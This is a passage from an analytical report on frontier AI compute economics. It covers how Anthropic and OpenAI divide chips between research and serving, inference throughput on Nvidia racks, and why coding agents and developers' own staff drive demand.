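Revenue offers a rough check on the serving estimate. Anthropic earned $16.286 billion in the half-year, so a serving bill below $3 billion means it spent less than about 18 cents on serving per dollar of revenue, down from about 60 cents in 2025. There is some reason to believe such a steep fall. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, reports that a new model generation is now typically about three times cheaper to serve. At unchanged prices, one such step would cut 60 cents to 20. However, the source is weak, and Anthropic may have moved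 some inference, such as that for free users, out of what Downing counts as serving.

Anthropic emphasises the ratio of its revenue to its compute spending, which Forlini puts at a little over two in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio does not show how compute is split between research and customers, because the spending includes research.

Rao also said, according to the same summary, that Anthropic will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Such a rule would help explain why research kept the larger share while revenue grew 14-fold. The company can probably change the split quickly, since Forlini describes software that decides which of Anthropic's workloads run on which chips across its cloud suppliers. The split could therefore vary widely from week to week, which a half-year average would not show.

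The table compares the research and serving splits of four developers. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
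| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | over $4.5 billion | under $3 billion | over 50% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The very high research shares at MiniMax and Z.ai probably reflect a shortage of customers more than a special commitment to research. Z.ai's revenue was $27 million in six months. A developer has to pay for experiments and training runs before it has anything to sell, and they cost no less if few people buy the result. OpenAI's research share was also higher when its revenue was smaller. Anthropic's figures are harder to explain this way, since research kept the larger share while sales rose very rapidly.

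### Anthropic's measure of compute allocation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three things for developers to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. The allocation figure divides the compute Anthropic uses for AI research and development into safety research and everything else, so it does not show the split between research and customers.

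The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety research between 13 and 20 July 2026. The share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only research and development that relies on AI to do the work. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous requests and outputs. These classifiers run alongside customers' requests, so most of their compute arguably belongs under serving.

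Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of chips understates its share of the company's effort. The percentage is hard to compare over time, because it would rise if a large training run ended, even if safety researchers' work hadn't changed. The amount of compute would be more informative. If 6% also held on average through the first half of 2026, safety research used at least $270 million of compute, which is more than Z.ai spent on all its research compute in a year.

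Anthropic says it includes compute in its measures of the speed of AI development because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is true of total compute, since outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from its power supply, but they cannot easily tell whether its chips are generating attempts for reinforcement learning or serving customers. Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes and plans to let outside evaluators check them using internal data.

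### The claim that inference takes two thirds of AI compute

These figures seem to conflict with a common claim about AI compute. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that inference would account for roughly two thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Its only source for these numbers is a January 2025 article for the World Economic Forum by Rodrigo Liang, who had a commercial interest in inference as a co-founder of SambaNova, which makes chips for it. Because of the article's date, its figures for 2025 and 2026 can only have been forecasts.

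Deloitte's forecast may still be roughly right, because it covers every AI chip in the world. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five frontier developers probably used less than half of world compute at the end of 2025. Companies that use the other chips to rank advertisements or run models trained elsewhere need much less compute for research.

Deloitte also classifies compute by kind of computation, so its inference figure includes the inference that developers do for research. If the five frontier developers use 38% of world compute, 60% of that goes to research, and 40% of the research compute is inference, then inference is 64% of their compute (40% for serving and 24% for research), even though most of it goes to research. For the world average to reach two thirds, inference would need to be about 68% of everyone else's compute. If inference meant serving alone, that share would need to be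 83%, which is high but possible for companies that mostly run finished models.

For 2025, Deloitte's figure and OpenAI's research share are both half, but this is a coincidence. Deloitte's figure covers all inference worldwide, while OpenAI's covers one company's research, some of which is inference.

Estimates of post-training compute differ for a similar reason. Deloitte cites an Nvidia estimate that post-training "in aggregate" takes 30 times the compute of training the original model. Epoch AI assumed that post-training OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models took 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. Nvidia's figure probably includes the many companies that each adapt a model for their own use, while Epoch AI counted only the developer's own post-training.

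Applying the two-thirds figure to a frontier developer's budget would give badly wrong results. It would put Anthropic's research compute at about $3 billion for the first half of 2026, but on Downing's reading, the company's filing implies at least $4.5 billion and perhaps more than $6 billion.

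## How much computing power do chat and agent requests take?

A typical chat request uses about 2.5 milliseconds of time on a rack of 72 modern Nvidia chips. One step of an agent's work has a much longer input and can take 40 times as much rack time, although servers that reuse earlier computation probably cut this to ten times or less. Research and customers share one fleet of chips, so a customer who moves from chat to agents uses far more capacity that could otherwise go to research.

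The 2.5 milliseconds and the factor of 40 follow from Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents the analysis as the personal view of two researchers, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, not of the whole institute. The analysis gives its formulas and inputs, though, so outsiders can check most of the steps.

### Reading the input and writing the output

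A model processes a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input tokens in parallel and stores some intermediate results for each one in the KV cache. (K and V stand for "keys" and "values", the numbers a model uses to refer back to earlier tokens.) In the second, called decode, it writes the output one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to load the model's weights (its parameters) and the whole KV cache from memory.

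During prefill, the chips load the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits this stage. Decode takes little arithmetic per token but a lot of loading, so its limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor.

Epoch AI estimates the time for each stage with a simple rule:

time = the longer of (time to do the arithmetic, time to move the data)

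The rule takes the longer time instead of the sum because the two can overlap. While a chip computes one layer of a neural network, it can load the weights of the next.

Nvidia's H200 chip is good evidence that memory limits decode. It has the same processor as the H100, so it can't do arithmetic any faster, but it has more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 when running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

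### One rack running one model

Epoch AI applied the rule to Kimi K2.6, the large open model mentioned earlier, on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The rack links 72 chips closely enough for them to run one model together. At peak it performs 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers and moves 576 terabytes a second to and from memory.

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but it uses only 32 billion of them to process each token. Each of these needs a multiplication and an addition, so a token requires 64 billion operations. At the rack's peak speed, 8,000 input tokens take 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

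Now suppose the rack serves B requests at once, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Epoch AI's times for the whole batch, in milliseconds, are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | 0.9 |
| Decode | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds is the time to load 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, once for each output token. This time is the same for one request or a thousand, because all requests in a batch share the weights. The 0.5 × B next to it is the time to read the KV caches, which are about 280 megabytes per request.

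Running the stages separately would waste hardware, because the memory is mostly idle during prefill and the processors are mostly idle during decode. Serving software therefore starts the prefill of the next batch while the current one is still in decode, a technique called chunked prefill. The arithmetic for both stages then totals 1.5 × B, and the data movement totals about 869 + 0.5 × B. The larger total determines the speed, and the two are equal when B is about 870.

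| Requests at once | Time per batch (ms) | Output tokens a second, whole rack | Output tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

Below 870 requests, adding users barely slows responses because they share the time spent loading the weights. Above 870, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users makes everyone wait longer without increasing the rack's total token output. The switching point is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Epoch AI's text gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 × B in one place and 0.5 × B in another, and the lower value would move the switch to about 1,090.

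The switch comes much earlier for longer inputs, at about 130 requests for inputs of 25,000 tokens. Doubling the input length doubles the size of the KV cache but quadruples the arithmetic for attention, because twice as many tokens each attend to twice as many others.

Another technique, speculative decoding, produces more tokens each time the weights are loaded. A small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, so each correct guess saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size, but multiplies total throughput by only 1.6 to 2 because it doesn't speed up prefill.

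### From peak speeds to measured ones

Real racks never reach their peak speeds. To estimate the shortfall, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same design, from the InferenceX benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data, which the calculation does not treat separately.

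These corrections reduce a GB200 rack's estimated output from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which do 1.5 times as much arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second all these racks could produce if they ran only Kimi K2.6 and every user received at least 35 tokens a second.

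| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | World output tokens a second | Input tokens read a second | Compute per output token, relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion | 1 |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion | 3.3 |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 64 billion | 40 |

As inputs lengthen from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, output falls roughly in proportion, so the racks read about 150 billion input tokens a second at both lengths. Beyond 25,000 tokens, attention starts to dominate the computation. Lengthening the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, a 16-fold increase, cuts output 40-fold. This is roughly what the formulas predict, because the arithmetic that makes up most of prefill for short inputs grows 16-fold, while the attention part grows 256-fold.

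The relative figures in the last column are probably more reliable than the totals. The largest Kimi runs that Epoch AI used for calibration were much smaller than a full rack, so the 400,000 is an extrapolation. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives 255 output tokens a second per chip as the best July 2026 result for Nvidia's B200 on requests of the same length, while Epoch AI's estimate works out at about 5,600 per chip in a GB200 rack. The comparison is unfair because SemiAnalysis measured a larger model (DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters), required 75 tokens a second for each user instead of 35, and used B200 chips in eight-chip servers. Wing cites measurements in which a rack produced 4,130 tokens a second per chip and a server 941, so linking more chips could explain a factor of about four. But a 22-fold gap is large even after allowing for these differences, so it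 seems safest to read the 20 billion as an upper estimate.

The total also covers only Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which provided about 40% of the world's AI compute. Adding Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and older Nvidia chips would raise it, as would adding chips that keep their memory on the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's LPU, which has no separate high-bandwidth memory but moves 150 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for each chip in a GB200 rack. However, such chips hold little data, so a large model has to be spread across many of them.

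### The cost of speed

Faster answers take more compute per token, because each load of the weights serves fewer users. MLCommons (2026), the industry body that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, now plots total output against speed per user instead of publishing one figure for each system.

Delivering tokens faster to each user can take far more computing power per token. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two November 2026 results for Nvidia's newest rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,900 tokens a second, but each user received 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens a second, but the system produced 804. Each token at the faster speed therefore took about 60 times as much of the system's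 time.

Providers would avoid running a rack for only five users if they could, so in practice speed takes less compute than that. But a developer that sells a premium fast mode can still use a lot of compute to generate fairly few tokens, and token counts don't reflect this.

### Why agents need more than user numbers suggest

Each step an agent takes adds its results to the input for the next, so the agent's requests get longer as the work goes on. In usage data cited by Epoch AI from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Requests from coding agents averaged about 25,000 input tokens, and a long coding session can reach several hundred thousand.

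Agents also make many more requests. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an Nvidia blog post, Koparkar (2026) uses OpenRouter data to estimate that agentic work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Nvidia benefits if people think agents need more chips, but the figure is not surprising. By Epoch AI's estimates, an agent that takes 30 steps, each with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would use about as much compute as 100 chat requests.

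If one user in a hundred switches from chat requests to the same number of requests with 128,000 input tokens each, and output tokens stay the same, the compute needed to serve all users rises by 39%. The fleet a developer needs therefore depends at least as much on who its users are and how many of them pay as on how many users it has.

Both examples, like Epoch AI's calculation, assume that the chips process the whole input for every request. In practice, most of an agent's input repeats what it sent in the previous step. SemiAnalysis found in August 2026 that agents' requests reused more than 95% of their context. A server that has kept the KV cache can skip prefill for the repeated part. With 95% reuse, a 128,000-token request needs prefill for only 6,400 tokens.

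The chips still have to read the whole cache for each output token, or for each group of tokens if speculative decoding works well. A cache for 128,000 tokens is about 4.5 gigabytes. Reading it 1,000 times would take about 8 milliseconds of a GB200 rack's time at full bandwidth, and 26 milliseconds at the 30% of that bandwidth that Epoch AI found in practice. The latter is about ten times as long as a whole chat request takes. Speculative decoding would lower the figure, so ten times is probably the upper end for an agent whose cache is always available.

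This also explains an apparent contradiction in Epoch AI's analysis, which describes long coding requests as more dependent on memory than short ones, even though they reach the arithmetic limit sooner under its formulas. The description fits agents that reuse their caches, while the formulas fit requests whose input is all new, such as a long document.

Memory also limits how many caches a provider can keep. A GB200 rack loaded with Kimi K2.6 has room for about 2,900 caches of 4.5 gigabytes each, and an agent's cache takes up space even while the agent waits for a test to finish. SemiAnalysis describes providers moving caches to ordinary memory and disks, and sending each request to the machine that already holds the right one. Nexithon Technologies reports a test of this by WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran 512 agent sessions at once on a server with eight B300 chips. When the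 server could keep caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier work. Adding shared disk storage increased output per chip 3.7 times. WEKA sells data storage and had an obvious interest in this result, but it suggests that the compute an agent needs depends heavily on how well a provider manages memory.

### What the Inference Performance Index measures

H100e leaves out memory, so in November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index compares how much inference chips can do on a fixed set of agent-style workloads, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Its unit is the GB300-equivalent, so a chip that scores 0.5 can do half as much of this work as a GB300.

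According to Nexithon Technologies' account of the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although the two processors are the same generation.

Memory capacity helps explain why a GB300 chip can do 25 times the work of an H100 with only 2.5 times the arithmetic capacity. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Kimi K2.6 would fill 500 of them, leaving 17.5 gigabytes per chip for KV caches. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, and its 72 chips can share one copy of the weights. That leaves about 280 gigabytes per chip for caches, 16 times as much. The gap would be smaller for a model that takes up only a small part of an H100 server's memory.

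Measured results also point to a very large difference. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many a system can run at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4, a 41-fold difference. The gap with the H100 would presumably be wider, since the H100 has less memory than the H200. The difference per megawatt was about 24-fold, which is the more useful comparison for a developer short of electricity.

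Nvidia expects the trend to continue with Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In August 2026 it announced that Vera Rubin had produced up to 30 times the agentic output per megawatt of the GB300 in Nvidia's own tests. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than ten times per watt in Vera Rubin's first results on an MLPerf benchmark for this kind of work. The workloads may differ, but the benchmark figure is safer for planning.

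The fleet estimates given earlier in H100e don't reflect the differences between chips in this index. One million H100s and 400,000 GB300s both count as one million H100e, but the GB300s could serve about ten times as many agents. A developer that has bought mostly new chips can therefore serve far more customers than one with the same H100e total in older chips. It gains much less in work that depends on arithmetic speed, such as pretraining. The index covers only one kind of work, and chips could rank differently for short chat requests.

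### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4 times a year. The arithmetic speed of the world's chips was growing at that rate and their memory bandwidth at 4.1 times a year, and the slower-growing of the two limits capacity in the long run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* replaces this with the direct estimate for agents mentioned earlier, which combines the index with chip sales. Capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, so the average unit of compute became about 1.8 times as useful for serving agents.

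One likely reason for the higher figure is the move from eight-chip servers to racks. Epoch AI's May calculation didn't include this gain because Epoch AI assumed that all the chips were already in racks.

Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year, and the research group Exponential View estimates similar growth across all providers. If the computing work grew tenfold too, the ratio of demand to supply would rise by a factor of 2.9 a year at the May rate of supply growth and 2.2 at the November rate.

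Token counts are a weak basis for that conclusion, partly because they don't show which models produced the tokens. Google's total includes the summaries at the top of its search results, which a small model can write with little compute. If most of the new tokens came from small models, the compute used to generate tokens grew much less than tenfold. Estimates of how many agents the world could run also depend mostly on model size. Based on the AA-AgentPerf result, the 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million coding agents at once if they did nothing else. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion agents in the near future, assuming they use cheap models.

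Falling prices also contributed to the growth. OpenAI's GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been. If halving the price doubles the number of tokens customers buy, demand that would have grown fivefold in a year at constant prices will grow tenfold if prices halve that year. Predicting a shortage requires knowing the growth at constant prices, which nobody has measured.

Efficiency gains can either reduce or increase demand for computing power. Better software lets the same chips produce more, and The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that software alone had doubled the output of its GB300 racks. Smaller models also catch up with older large ones, so customers can switch to them and free up chips. But cheaper and better models make new uses worthwhile, and developers may use the savings to let models think for longer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds evidence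 of longer thinking. Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI inference fell by about half in a year (0.73 log points), but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. The quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points. The rise in tokens per task does not depend on that adjustment, and it means that some of the growth in tokens comes from longer answers to the same requests.

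Epoch AI also estimated demand from software engineers, who are the heaviest users. Apple reportedly allowed some of its engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about a million output tokens each per day. About 14 million engineers worldwide used AI daily in 2025. If they all used as much as Meta's employees did or as Apple's limit allowed, they would need between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens a second.

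Epoch AI points out that the chips would struggle to meet this demand with inputs of 128,000 tokens, for which capacity is only 0.5 billion. But it estimated both companies' usage by assuming 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output. At that ratio, the chips' capacity is 6 billion, so the engineers would need between 3% and 67% of it. The higher figure also assumes that every engineer reaches Apple's spending limit every day.

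The world total needs a similar correction. Exponential View's estimate comes to about 5 billion tokens a second, presumably including input. At 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 190 million output tokens a second, or 3% of capacity. If these numbers are right, a shortage would be years away, even with demand growing tenfold.

Yet there were signs of a shortage in 2026. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, and the price of renting chips rose sharply. Part of the explanation is that frontier models take more compute to run than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 was 7.5 times as expensive per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI kept half of the price while Kimi's developer sold at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would take nearly four times as much compute per token. If half of the chips were also busy with research, as at OpenAI in 2025, the two corrections would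 reduce spare capacity from about 30 times current use to about four times. Peaks in demand, faster service and an overestimate of what racks can produce could plausibly account for the remaining spare capacity.

The most recent evidence on demand is Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers would pay. Doubling every month would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, so this rate cannot last long. While it does, OpenAI's staff compete with its customers for the same memory and chips.

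Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller models that improve quickly enough to do the same jobs. A frontier developer's compute needs would then depend less on how many customers it has. The developer could move its free users to a small model and keep the largest for coding and research, but most people would then not get its best model.

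## How much demand comes from consumers, companies and the developers' own agents?

Moving free users to a smaller model would free up much more computing power at OpenAI than at Anthropic. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying. Anthropic earned 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026 from about 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000. Neither company publishes how its serving compute is divided between consumers and companies, so outsiders have to estimate it from revenue, user numbers and token counts. Demand from the developers' own staff is still small but is growing much faster than demand from consumers or companies.

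### Who pays Anthropic

*Anthropic*, by the research firm Sacra, summarises the customer figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus. The 11,900 large customers paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers paid the other $9.2 billion, an average of $229 each, which is slightly less than a year of the $20-a-month Claude Pro plan. Most of them must have paid less than that, since a few are businesses that spend tens of thousands of dollars.

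Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though each provided less than 10%. In the third quarter the top five provided only 21%, which implies about 29% in the first half if they were the same five firms. So Anthropic was becoming less dependent on its largest customers, but losing one could still cut its revenue by several percent.

Before the public filing, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put business clients' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%. This is compatible with the 74% figure, which excludes businesses that pay less than $100,000 a year.

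### Why revenue is a poor guide to compute

Free users take compute and bring in no revenue. The imaginary developer from earlier sections uses 45 units of its fleet for serving: 25 for companies, 8 for paying consumers and 12 for free users. If it earns the same amount per unit from all paying customers, companies provide 76% of its revenue (25 of every 33 dollars) but use only 56% of its serving compute.

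Flat fees also distort the comparison. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions. If a dollar of subscription revenue paid for three times as much compute as a dollar of usage charges, subscribers would use 44% of the serving compute.

The factor of three is invented, but heavy users can easily exceed it. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* is about Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. OpenAI let subscribers run OpenClaw agents for $23 a month. Anthropic blocked its subscribers from doing the same because it concluded that flat fees couldn't cover the cost of the compute.

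Prices also differ between models. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. If Fable takes less than five times as much compute per token, its customers account for a larger share of revenue than of compute use.

Consumer and company demand are hard to separate. Many firms build Claude into their own products, so a person who uses one of those products adds to Anthropic's revenue from companies.

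### Consumers

Ordinary chat may need little compute. If a billion people each sent ten requests a day, and each request took 2.5 milliseconds on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, as Epoch AI's calculation implies, the requests would keep about 290 racks busy around the clock. Those racks amount to 53,000 H100e, or 3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

However, at the speed SemiAnalysis measured, which is 1/22 of Epoch AI's estimate, the same requests would take two thirds of the fleet. That is more than OpenAI used for all its customers in 2025, so the true share must be lower. Outsiders can't narrow the range much without knowing how many requests people send and which models answer them.

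A billion people is about an eighth of the world's population, so the number of users can double at most three more times. More of the growth will have to come from people using AI more often or for longer tasks. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, which is some evidence that people are using it more often. Google's Gemini app, which competes for the same people, passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, although that count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

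OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and Go tiers. Advertising would raise the consumer share of its revenue without changing how much compute anyone uses, which is another reason not to infer compute shares from revenue shares. It could change compute use later if the income led OpenAI to give free users larger models. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements.

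Personal agents could raise compute per consumer much more than extra chatting would. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, after a September launch for people on more expensive plans. A Dot can act without waiting for a request, browsing the web, sending email and buying things through the accounts its owner connects. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's equivalent, in a month and a half. Some of those accounts may be unused, and neither company has given a figure for compute per user.

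The closest evidence comes from coding agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in the previous 28 days. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of personal accounts' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore generated at least about 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average person generated in ChatGPT.

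Output tokens understate the difference, because agents read more input for each token they write. If Codex requests were as long as typical coding-agent requests, and the servers reused none of their earlier work, Codex would take about 40% of the compute behind personal accounts. Reusing earlier work would lower that share towards 16.5%, but Codex users probably run larger models than people on the free plan, which would raise it again.

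If Muse's 10 million account holders generated as many tokens as Codex users, they would produce as much output as 200 million ordinary ChatGPT users. That estimate is probably far too high, since an agent that sorts email writes much less than one that builds software, though a personal agent can keep working while its owner sleeps.

### Companies and their coding agents

Agents already produce most of the output that companies generate with OpenAI's products. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of people with business accounts used Codex, which produced 63.3% of those accounts' output tokens. On the same assumptions as before, Codex would use 85% of the compute for those accounts, or roughly 63% if reuse eliminated all the compute needed to read longer input. These figures exclude firms that call OpenAI's models directly from their own software.

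The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026, doubling about every nine weeks. Use grew fastest among people who don't write software. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that their number grew 189-fold in business accounts and 137-fold in personal ones between August 2025 and early June 2026. These multiples are so large mostly because few of these people used Codex at the start, when it was a tool for programmers. All the figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* points out.

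Anthropic depends even more heavily on coding. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at 54% of enterprise coding and warns that revenue would suffer if demand for coding levelled off.

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including over 60% of computing and publishing firms. New adopters could sustain growth in demand for years, but each may need less compute than the early ones, because software companies were the quickest to adopt AI and the heaviest users.

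### Have companies cut their spending?

Complaints about AI bills became common in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes customers discovering how much they were spending on Claude, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. These reports are evidence of disappointment, but they don't show that firms later spent less.

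An AI consultant also told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is hard to believe as told, because that would be about a third of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or 13% in the second.

Total spending on Claude kept rising after these complaints. Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly $50 billion when Axios reported them, and Sacra estimates that it reached $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. Customers from a year earlier were together paying roughly nine times as much, even counting those who had left or cut back. But cuts that began in the summer would barely show in a comparison with a year earlier.

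The quarterly figures give more reason to suspect some restraint. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The company estimates that price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back raises the growth to 52%, so cheaper tokens explain little of the slowdown.

There are other explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's that summer, and mentions claims that customers use less AI at that time of year. If customers were moving to OpenAI, their total spending may not have fallen. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model budget to OpenAI because Anthropic had begun selling a competing product.

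Companies can also reduce their AI bills by switching to an open-weight model. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Such switches may reduce demand for frontier developers' models without changing total demand for AI chips, and the loss would not appear in worldwide token counts.

Anthropic could also lose revenue by enforcing its rules. It estimates that customers who violate its usage policy or commercial terms provided about $2 billion, or 5 to 7% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Banning them would free up compute for other customers.

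This evidence most likely means that spending growth slowed and some customers switched suppliers. There is no good evidence yet that companies as a whole reduced their spending.

### The developers' own agents

OpenAI's staff use agents far more heavily than its customers do. The staff have no usage limits, and nearly all of them use Codex, which produces 99.8% of the tokens they generate across Codex and ChatGPT. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

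Emberson's October estimate that researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month is based on OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, multiplied the tokens each researcher used by the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day by mid-August, up from $14 in late March according to the investor Tunguz. That is a doubling about every 26 days. Epoch AI fitted a growth curve whose slope could change at certain dates, so the monthly doubling describes only the latest stretch of data.

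OpenAI put the October median at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is four times the August figure, or about one doubling a month, which matches the earlier trend.

The growth was uneven, however. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that the median levelled off at around $150 a day in June and July before jumping in late July. His best guess is that researchers had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

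If so, a higher price per token may account for some of the increase. OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August, and 5.7 for each researcher in October. So running time rose by a factor of about 1.8 while the dollar value quadrupled. Either the agents generated more tokens an hour or each token had a higher price. The comparison is rough because the running times are averages and the dollar values are medians.

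Valuing tokens at list prices also overstates what they cost OpenAI, because list prices include its profit margin, which Epoch AI guessed was half the price for GPT-5.5. When chips are scarce, list prices are a better measure of what OpenAI gives up by using the tokens itself, since it could sell them to customers instead.

#### Why monthly doubling cannot continue

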